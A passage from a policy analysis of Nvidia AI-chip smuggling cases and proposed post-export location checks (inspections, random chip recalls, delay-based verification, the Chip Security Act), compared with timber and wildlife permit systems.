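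The buyer's data-centre capacity was a warning sign that did not depend on labels or documents. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, drawing on Bloomberg reporting, identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Officials say OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity its servers would have needed, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation.

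The officials' figure can be checked roughly. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, so together they would need nearly 90 megawatts, not counting cooling. Newer servers cost more and use more power, so the same money would buy fewer of them and each would draw more, but the total power demand would still be far more than a young company could hide in a rented building.

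### The site visit in Taiwan

In Taiwan, the rules already required checks for that kind of mismatch. According to prosecutors cited by Focus Taiwan, buyers of high-end servers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document their end users and agree not to resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, Nvidia and Super Micro staff also had to visit the site.

On 24 August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, over an order for 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. The supposed end user, Flying Tiger, was to install the servers in a facility rented from Chief Telecom. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that Chief Telecom had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. The Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee allegedly took unsuspecting colleagues to inspect the data centre, hid the fact that Flying Tiger had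 never leased enough space, and recorded the inspection as complete (TNW, 2026).

Of the 130 servers, 74 went to China. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) reports that 50 of these went through Indonesia, eight through Japan and the rest directly. The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China* reports that Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56, which were supposedly going to a company in Japan, after noticing irregularities in the papers. The charges are mainly breach of trust and forgery, because sending the servers to China was not itself a crime in Taiwan. Prosecutors want sentences of up to five years for seven of the defendants, and two have confessed.

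This case failed the condition that someone accountable keeps the record. If the prosecutors are right, the people responsible for the site check were helping the smugglers. GZERO Media points out that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. A registry would have the same weakness if salespeople could make the entries. Someone who earned nothing from the sale would have had a good chance of catching the problem before delivery by asking Chief Telecom how much spare electrical capacity it had.

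The customs seizure kept 43% of the order from leaving Taiwan, but because it was an export check, it did nothing about servers that had already left.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents out computing power, is harder to judge. US authorities have not announced charges against it. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out a timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published in mid-November 2026. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

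An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. GZERO Media reports that some of Megaspeed's servers allegedly ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

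There were ambiguous signals here too. Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba was reportedly Megaspeed's biggest customer and, through subsidiaries, a lender to it. This pattern might fit a company smuggling servers to China or one renting servers in Malaysia to Alibaba, the kind of business that the November 2026 rule now restricts. Counting the machines on site and confirming that they are genuine can distinguish the two. If the alleged diversion took place, both the record of handovers and timely detection failed.

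Commerce was slow to respond, adding Megaspeed to the Entity List only in late November 2026, about 17 months after the site visit, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Meanwhile, a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after its parent was put on the "no sell" list, according to a New York Times report that Tom's Hardware cites. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission. If it did, the shipments were lawful when they left, and the fault lies with the government for approving deliveries to a group it was investigating.

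### How many chips got through

According to Engadget, US officials believe that smugglers have taken at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors into China. That number was originally the capacity of dozens of data centres that operators were building in western China. Capacity is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled, because a builder may plan for chips that never arrive or fill the racks with legal ones. Engadget does not report how the officials reached their figure or give a range for it.

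The sums in the individual cases allow a rough cross-check. With eight chips in each server, Lui's alleged order works out at about $35,000 a chip. GZERO Media puts the 74 Taiwanese servers at roughly $40 million, or about $68,000 a chip. Dividing the alleged values by these prices gives the following:

| What the total includes | Value | Chips at $68,000 | Chips at $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments that prosecutors say went to China: Super Micro in April–May 2025, Lui, Taiwan | $0.85 billion | 12,500 | 24,000 |
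| All $2.5 billion of the Super Micro sales, Lui, Taiwan, Texas, and the $2 billion claim about Megaspeed | $5 billion | 74,000 | 143,000 |

The second row's estimate is high in that it treats an uncharged claim as true and includes Texan chips that never left the US, but it omits smugglers who haven't been caught. Transformer cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months, though some of those chips may also be counted in these cases. The officials' figure of 115,000 chips falls within the second row's range, so it is at least plausible, though both figures may come from the same investigations. It equals about an eighth of the 879,000 chips that Commerce approved for sale to China.

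### Nvidia's answer

Critics say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had nowhere to put its servers. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg, as quoted by Engadget, that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America, not a "red flag". The spokesperson added that a young company can use servers as collateral to help it raise money and obtain data-centre space.

Companies do order hardware before their buildings are ready, and a rule that every buyer must have its power connected first would hurt honest newcomers. But a growth plan explains such a gap only for a while, and OBON's purchases allegedly continued for about two years. Super Micro's compliance team evidently thought the gap mattered, because it held up shipments. If the indictment is right, the conspirators thought so too, since they forged leases.

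Nvidia also argues that progress at Huawei means Chinese buyers no longer need to smuggle, but black-market prices suggest otherwise. TNW has reported B300 servers selling in China for around $1 million each, nearly double the American price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they had a satisfactory domestic alternative.

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* observes that the company's tone has since changed, and Nvidia told the newspaper it would work with the Taiwanese authorities. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia has also told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. No authority has charged Nvidia itself with smuggling. It is unclear whether a missing 100 megawatts would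 be enough to meet the knowledge standard.

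## Checking where the chips are after delivery

A government can check whether the 512 chips are still in Johor by sending someone to look, inspecting the site over a video link, ordering the operator to hand in a random selection of chips, or timing the chips' replies to a signal. Avellar and Grunewald considered only methods that could be in operation within about a year. They rate effectiveness as high if state-backed buyers, shell companies and professional smugglers would all find the method difficult to evade, and as medium if a sophisticated actor could evade it. They did not test the methods, so the ratings below are their judgement.

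| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Inspection through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during installation only | Similar systems exist |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Similar systems exist |
| Random return of chips | High | Relatively invasive | No |
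| Delay-based location verification | High | Not invasive | No |

BIS could do much of this work itself or leave it to independent auditors, although it has no system for accrediting them yet. One reason to use auditors is the agency's limited budget. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough.

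### Sending an inspector

Before a visit to Johor, the operator would send the inspectors its licence, end-use statement, delivery records, rack map and list of serial numbers. It would also name the employees who would show them round, which could help the inspectors spot an impostor. In the Super Micro case, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

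On site, the inspectors would confirm who their guides are, pick a random sample of chips and compare their serial numbers with the list. They should also look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and check that the machines run. Afterwards they would upload photographs marked with the time and place, and BIS could consult their report when the operator next applies for a licence.

Inspections take a lot of labour and travel, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where another check has found something odd. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there, though even without a list they can notice that a building is too small for the number of servers its owner bought.

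An inspection covers only the place inspectors visit. In the late 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq. It later began to draw on everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. An inspector who finds 100 chips missing in Johor won't know from the inspection alone where they went, so the comparable information for chips would include purchases, power contracts and shipping records.

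### Inspecting by video

Fixed cameras would let BIS look at the servers without sending anyone to Malaysia. The IAEA already uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material. In a data centre, each camera would hold a cryptographic certificate proving which device produced the footage. Each would also sit within view of another camera, which would record anyone who interfered with it.

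Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to show a particular rack, have a server opened, or hold up a code.

Those unpredictable requests mainly guard against AI-generated video, which could replace the live picture with one of a compliant data centre. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using laser scanners to detect movement around the servers, as some nuclear facilities do, so that a cheat would have to fool several systems at once. Even genuine video shows only what the equipment looks like, so a replica server with good labels could pass unless the auditor also had it switched on and checked its key.

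### Recalling chips at random

BIS could instead order owners to send chips in for inspection. It would draw serial numbers at random from a registry, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips and return them. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time, and BIS could require owners to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

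Suppose a tenth of an operator's chips are missing. Each chip that BIS recalls has a 90% chance of being present, so the chance that 30 recalled chips are all present is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Recalling 30 chips therefore finds at least one missing with 96% probability. If only 1% are missing, the same recall finds a missing chip just 26% of the time, and BIS would need to recall about 300 to raise that to 95%.

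The required sample size hardly depends on the size of the fleet if the fleet is much larger than the sample. An operator with 100,000 chips could spare 300 fairly easily, and the recall would probably reveal a loss of 1,000 chips, worth $35 million at the lower of the two prices used earlier. But in Johor, one per cent of the 512 chips is about five, and BIS would have to recall around 230, nearly half the total, to have a 95% chance of noticing that five were missing.

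Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on operators to be small because data centres already replace faulty chips and BIS could lend substitutes from a reserve. That may be a little optimistic, because a technician usually has to shut down an entire eight-accelerator server to remove one chip.

The US government would also have to provide secure storage and train staff to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. It could limit the expense by starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A late or missing chip would be grounds for an investigation, though it wouldn't prove smuggling. The method depends on an ownership registry that BIS has not created.

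### Timing a reply

In delay-based location verification, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, asks the chip for a signed reply, as in attestation, and times the reply. The signature shows which chip replied. Because no signal travels faster than light, the elapsed time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away, and in practice longer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. A chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, could easily answer within 5 milliseconds.

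A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, since the chip might be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Johor. Even a fast reply only places the chip within a large area. A circle with a 500 km radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the Johor operator could sell its servers to another Malaysian company without permission and the chips would still pass the check. Replies to several servers would narrow the area, but they couldn't show who owns the chips.

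The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. About 360 chips would cost $12.5 million. They report that a rudimentary version of the method has worked on the H100.

A determined adversary can manipulate the timing. The proposed safeguards are a registry that assigns each chip to a particular site and a dense network of landmark servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using timing as a continuous check and adding video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Without those additions, their rating of "high" seems generous.

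This method cannot locate chips that are in transit or switched off, so BIS would not detect a reseller sending a crated server to China instead of Johor. If the Super Micro buyer never connected the servers it allegedly passed on, the timing check could not have located them.

A missing reply can still be useful if someone expects one. A licence could set a date by which every chip must have replied from its approved site, and BIS could then ask about any that hadn't. BIS would then notice, a few weeks late, a warehouse diversion that would otherwise go unnoticed.

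None of these checks would show that the Johor operator had started renting its chips to a company in Shanghai. To detect that, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing each customer receives. The operator would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the time, then compare the result with its bills. They rate this as medium, partly because a customer can split its work among several providers. An auditor checking the limit in the November 2026 rule would also have to look at how many chips covered companies had at once.

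### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already offers a program, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its chips are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how the program collects data on each server and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Most of the data are about things such as temperature, power use and faults. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's technology could also estimate which country a chip was in from how long the chip took to communicate with the company's servers.

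At first, customers could choose whether to install the software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline it. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in early November Nvidia started requiring Southeast Asian companies to enrol if they wanted to become official cloud partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips.

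On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. The company has not said what happens to a customer that refuses. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has also not given a starting date or a method for verifying location during a BIS audit.

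More than 100,000 chips is a substantial number, but US officials believe smugglers have taken 115,000 to China, and those chips are presumably not enrolled. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the operator controls the software and can disable or remove it. If 500 chips suddenly stopped reporting, that would be a warning sign, provided that Nvidia told BIS.

The software is weakest for Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, which appear in several of the smuggling cases. Converge Digest says that the software supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but that attestation works only for the last two. Operators can therefore report on an H100 or H200 through Fleet Intelligence, but the service cannot confirm cryptographically that the report comes from the right chip. A basic timing check has worked on the H100, so Nvidia may be able to provide some of this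 confirmation.

It also matters who sees the results. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips deployed by Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under criminal investigation. But a data-centre landlord in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. If Megaspeed had servers in that building, a count made before April could not show where they went. BIS would need either regular access to the data or auditors who don't work for the seller.

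### Putting the check inside the chip

Rajaraman and colleagues propose changing the hardware so that the check doesn't involve the operator's software. Each accelerator would come in a package with a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a lock. A licensed telecoms company would run a private 5G network at every approved data centre, and the chip would use it to answer timed challenges from a regulator. After passing a check, the chip would receive a short "lease" to keep computing. If the lease ran out, the chip would stop working until it passed again.

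An earlier proposal, PowerCATS, timed signals over the power line and erased the chip's key after a failed check, so the chip could not start up again. That penalty is harsh because even an honest chip will eventually reply late if it is checked often enough. The 5G design sets its time limit so that about one honest reply in a thousand arrives too late. With leases, a late reply interrupts the chip's work only briefly. The regulator becomes suspicious only when at least nine of the last 1,000 replies fail, which would happen to an honest chip in about one in a million such windows if the delays are independent.

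The more the timing of honest replies varies, the less precisely the regulator can locate a chip. It has to accept nearly all of the slow honest replies, and every extra millisecond it allows lets a chip pass from about 100 km farther away. In the team's simulations of ordinary 5G, the allowance was 39.28 milliseconds, or almost 4,000 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. A low-delay form of 5G reduced it to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km.

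Those results come from a simulated network with a single chip and no other traffic. The team expects one network to serve hundreds or thousands of chips, and it has not yet simulated checking a chip's reported position against the telecoms company's records. Even if the whole system works, manufacturers could build it only into new chips, so BIS would still need another way to check the H100s and B200s that are already abroad.

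### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, supporters cited the Super Micro indictment and a congressional report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model.

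Lawmakers then set out to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Chow reported the move in July (2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and the two chambers have since been negotiating a common text.

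*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) cites unnamed sources as saying that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from a lawmaker to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, which had changed little. On the same day the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a large package that may include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) quotes him saying that the text would have to come out that weekend. Some Democrats also want the package to cut off funding for the war with Iran, which could delay it.

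The final wording is therefore still open. The best guide is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill on 28 June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to let someone verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country that Commerce names. If the president signed the bill in mid-December 2026, a report to Congress on possible mechanisms would be due by July 2027, draft rules by September and the requirement itself by December.

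"Mechanism" has a broad meaning here. Commerce could accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American-owned company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for
- timed replies to a landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that gives significant confidence

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. In remarks quoted by Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren described the aim as tagging every chip that leaves the country "so we can tell what country it goes to". Huizenga's text would allow such tagging but would not require it. An American-owned data centre might satisfy Commerce with regular signed statements if it could show that it kept secure control of the chips until their disposal.

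The text would also authorise Commerce to record each exported chip's location and current end user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. Random recalls and timing checks both need such a registry, but Commerce would not have to create it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues for making the registry compulsory. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so operators could have time to prepare.

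The deadlines are also longer now. Rehman notes that the 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the basic requirement, and the current one gives it a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to study them and up to two more to require them. The committee text that Rehman quotes and Huizenga's text also differ on reporting. The March text required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, while the June text says only that the rule "may include" such a duty. Without it, BIS might not learn that a chip had stopped responding.

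Commerce could waive the requirements altogether if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and that its existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

Huizenga's text states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch (which would let someone disable a chip remotely), a geofence (a lock that stops the chip working outside a set area), physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The Act would therefore not oblige Commerce to demand the lock in the 5G design. Press summaries often treat the Act as banning kill switches, but the clause does not forbid any of these features or limit the department's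 other enforcement powers.

The defence bill could still fail or change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce* says that a clash with the president is possible, and that Congress will probably return to the subject in 2027 if this attempt fails.

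### The dispute over back doors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner's control. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. The regulator did not publish evidence that the H20 contained a back door.

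In a blog post that August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had back doors or kill switches and said they should not have them. He argued that a permanent control in the hardware is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments can find and the owner cannot remove. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way in and turned out to have security flaws. He distinguished such features from phone-tracking software, which the user can turn off.

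That explains how Nvidia could oppose a legal mandate while building Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs the program, anyone can inspect its code, and Jacobs reports that it cannot disable a chip or change how it behaves. The program does differ from a mandate in these ways, but it also lets the operator switch off the tracking, which a smuggler would want to do.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has also argued that tracking might not work. In March 2026 it called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia was more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, by his account, the company's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster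 said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes it hard to argue that no form of tracking is feasible, although a voluntary tool for cooperative customers is easier to build than one that must withstand tampering by the owner.

On security, supporters of the Act can answer that a timing check needs very little access. The chip's signed reply reveals nothing about the work it is doing. Commerce could also accept audits in countries that won't allow signals to American servers. Huizenga's text requires it to consider local privacy and data laws.

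This is a good answer to the claim that any location check amounts to a kill switch, but it is less convincing as a promise about the future. Huizenga's text would require Commerce to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips and to consider requiring stronger mechanisms later. Researchers are already designing chips that stop working when a location check fails. A foreign buyer also has to trust the manufacturer's firmware updates, which could in principle add functions the chip lacked on delivery.

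The problem would be greatest for licensed sales to China. Huizenga's text covers chips exported to any foreign country, so H200s that BIS had approved for Tencent or Alibaba would also need a mechanism for checking their location. The buyers would have to let auditors into their data centres, let their chips respond to a foreign server, or make some other arrangement that satisfied Commerce. They would also have to answer to a Chinese regulator that had summoned Nvidia over the mere possibility of tracking.

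## Export licences that importing states check at the border: timber, wildlife and rough diamonds

In every check described so far, the exporting country or a company inspects goods abroad. The importing state could do some of these checks itself. If Malaysian customs officers turned away any crate of accelerators that lacked a valid US licence, a smuggler would have to deceive both the US government and Malaysian officers who could inspect the goods.

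An authority in the exporting country generally issues a document for each shipment of certain timber, endangered wildlife or rough diamonds, and the importing country refuses goods that arrive without it.

### Timber

The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2173/2005* (2005) prohibits imports of listed timber products from a partner country unless a FLEGT licence covers the shipment. The licence is named after the EU's 2003 action plan on Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade. A partner country is one that has signed an agreement with the EU and appears in the regulation's annex. Timber from other countries needs no FLEGT licence.

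The agreement sets out which of the partner's own laws the timber must comply with and how compliance will be checked. In Indonesia, the first country to issue licences, every company that produces, processes, trades or exports wood needs a legality certificate under the national SVLK system. Independent auditors grant or refuse the certificates, according to *Orangutan habitat in Indonesian Borneo faces imminent threat of destruction* by Earthsight, a British group that investigates environmental crime. The forestry ministry authorises some of the same auditing firms to issue the export licences.

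Suppose a mill in Java sells a container of plywood to an importer in Rotterdam. The mill holds its legality certificate, and an Indonesian licensing body issues a FLEGT licence for the shipment. While the ship is at sea, the importer submits the licence to the Dutch "competent authority", which the Netherlands has appointed to check these documents. Officials compare the licence with a specimen from Indonesia and can look it up in that country's licensing database. The EU's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1024/2008* (2008) requires them to reject a licence that has expired or that has alterations the licensing body has not confirmed.

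If everything matches, the authority accepts the licence and informs customs. The importer's customs declaration must include the licence number, and customs may release the plywood only once the licence has been accepted. In Britain, which kept the scheme after leaving the EU, officials verify licences within two working days for sea freight and four working hours for air freight, according to the UK government's *FLEGT report 2023 to 2024*.

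Suppose the licence gives a weight of 20 tonnes and the container holds 21.5. The Commission's rules treat a difference of up to 10% in weight or volume as a match, so the plywood can go through. If the container holds 23 tonnes, the officials can query Indonesia's Licence Information Unit and have the container opened. Customs can detain the wood in the meantime, usually at the importer's expense. If the licence does not match the shipment, the authority cannot accept it and the plywood cannot enter the market. Most EU countries can also confiscate the plywood.

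A 10% tolerance is reasonable for wood because its weight changes as it dries, but the same tolerance applied to the 512 accelerators bound for Johor would allow 51 to go missing.

### What the timber checks caught

Indonesia has issued FLEGT timber licences since November 2016. The European Commission's *Annual Synthesis Report for the year 2018* (2020) covers the second full year of licensing, when the UK was still an EU member. Two British reports cover later years.

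| Period | Licences | Rejected | Physical inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 31,785 received | 66 | 265 |
| UK, April 2022 to March 2023 | 4,345 checked | 2 | No figure |
| UK, April 2023 to March 2024 | 4,429 checked | 2 | 4 |

Officials rejected about 0.2% of timber licences in the EU in 2018 and less than 0.05% in Britain. That could mean nearly all the timber was in order, or that comparing documents with each other seldom reveals problems. Physical inspections are a better guide. In 94% of the 265 inspections in 2018, the shipment matched its licence, so about 16 did not. Many countries chose shipments that looked risky, so the 6% mismatch rate may not hold for the rest. Some of the mismatches may also have been clerical errors.

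Britain aims to physically inspect 0.3% of licensed timber shipments. If each licence covered one shipment, that would have meant about 13 inspections in 2023–24, but the Border Force carried out four. On the same assumption, a container of Indonesian furniture arriving in Britain that year had less than one chance in a thousand of being opened to compare its contents with the licence. The UK government's *FLEGT report 2022 to 2023* gives no inspection figures for the previous year because the Border Force supplied no data.

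Even by opening a container, an official can check only whether the wood is of the right kind and quantity. The official has to rely on the audit in Indonesia for whether the wood was felled legally, and auditors can be misled. Earthsight found that two auditing firms had certified companies connected with a plantation project in Papua without knowing of allegations that the project's permits were fake. If the allegations are true, a European official could have checked a licence for that wood perfectly and still admitted illegal timber. The system does sometimes catch offenders. One company in Borneo lost its certificate, at least temporarily, after an assessment found that it had felled trees in areas scheduled for later years.

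### Ghana, and the new deforestation rules

In August 2025, Ghana became the second country to issue FLEGT licences, about 16 years after agreeing to do so. The last hurdle was getting Ghana's parliament to ratify 131 timber contracts, according to *Ghana Breaks New Ground in Forest Governance* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Mongabay's *Ghana begins sustainable wood exports to EU under new license* (2025) reports that the first batch was six licences for five companies.

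The EU had planned to require licences from 8 July 2025, but Ghana could not begin issuing them before 30 June. Ships take two to eight weeks to reach Europe, and a European Parliament document warned that timber already at sea would arrive without a licence and be unable to enter. The EU postponed the requirement, and customs offices began asking for the licence on 8 October, according to Spain's Agencia Tributaria. A Ghanaian forestry official has since called the trade "seamless and incident-free", in Opemsuo's *Ghana Reports “Seamless” FLEGT Trade With EU* (2026), but this is the exporter's own account and covers less than a year of trading.

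The licence that Ghana spent 16 years on now saves EU importers less work. Under the EU's older timber law, importers of licensed wood could skip the "due diligence" (research into the wood's origin and the risk of illegality) that other importers had to do. Britain still offers this exemption, known as the "green lane". The EU's deforestation regulation, which replaces the older law, also covers whether anyone recently cleared or degraded forest to produce the goods. In the consolidated text from the European Union (2024), a valid FLEGT licence still counts as proof that the timber is legal, but the importer must also collect the coordinates of every plot where the trees grew and evidence that the products are deforestation-free.

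The EU Deforestation Regulation's new requirements will apply to timber companies of all sizes from 30 December 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation*. Lawmakers have already delayed them twice. In May the European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) proposed no further change to the regulation itself.

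Legality was too narrow a test for the EU's purposes because it didn't exclude wood from newly cleared forest. For *Risky Business* (2025), Earthsight and its Indonesian partner Auriga Nusantara used nearly 10,000 unpublished documents submitted to the Indonesian authorities, along with satellite images and trade records, to trace such wood from Borneo to European importers. The five largest users of this wood in 2024 all exported to the EU, according to Mongabay's *EU deforestation law nudges timber trade, Indonesia probe shows, but risks persist* (2026). These findings don't prove that any FLEGT licence was false, because Indonesian law allows some companies to clear forest.

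Earthsight's *The EUDR Is Working* reports that several of the companies named in the investigation have since taken steps to exclude this wood from their supply chains. Earthsight, which supports the regulation, credits it with the change, although the publicity may also have helped. Mongabay reports that imports from high-risk suppliers continued in 2025.

### Wildlife

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), in force since 1975, has more than 180 parties and covers about 40,000 species of animals and plants. Each party appoints a management authority to issue permits and a scientific authority to advise on whether the trade would harm the species' survival.

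Most species listed under CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, are in Appendix II, which covers species that could become threatened if trade were uncontrolled. The exporting country issues a permit if the specimen was legally obtained and its scientific authority finds that the export won't harm the species. The importing country must require that permit before it lets the specimen in.

For species threatened with extinction, which are listed in Appendix I, the trader needs permits from both the importing and exporting countries. The importing country decides first, and it must refuse if the purpose is mainly commercial. The exporting country may issue its permit only once it is satisfied that the import permit exists. Drug controls use a similar sequence. A corrupt official in one country therefore can't authorise the trade alone, provided that the other country's authority does its job.

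Traders have forged permits, altered the quantities on them and used the same permit twice. To prevent reuse, the treaty limits each permit to one consignment, which must be exported within six months of issue, and requires the importing authority to cancel and keep the original. The standard form also has a box where an official at the port of departure records the quantity actually shipped, so a trader who ships 300 parrots on a permit for 500 can't use it later for another 200. These safeguards work only if officials record the quantity at export and collect the permit at import.

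Electronic permits make these frauds harder. An officer can query the issuing country's database instead of judging whether a stamp is genuine, and the system can mark the permit as used. But some countries still accept paper permits, and smugglers can route shipments through them.

Checking a permit against a database does not help when the issuing authority puts false information on a genuine permit. Between 2009 and 2011, Guinean export permits described chimpanzees and gorillas bound for China as bred in captivity, a status that the convention treats more leniently. Guinea had no facility that bred them, but China admitted more than 100 chimpanzees and ten gorillas. The animals matched the species and number on the permits. The false information was the code for their origin, which a border officer cannot check by looking at the animal. Guinea later convicted the former head of its permit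 office.

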